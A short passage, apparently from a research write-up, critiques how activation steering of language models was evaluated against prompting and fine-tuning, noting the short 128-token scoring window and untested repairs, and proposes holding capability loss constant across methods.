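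Short answers may make steering look safer than it is. SteerScope scored relevance and fluency on at most 128 tokens, so it would miss a loop that begins later. On the other hand, the suite did not test several promising repairs, including constrained ablation, SKOP and AlphaSteer, which might narrow the gap with prompting.

Few of the comparisons held the effect constant. A better experiment would set the same limit on capability loss for prompting, steering and fine-tuning, like the limits Raj used for CAA. It could then compare how much of the behavior each method produced and how many harmful requests each model answered.
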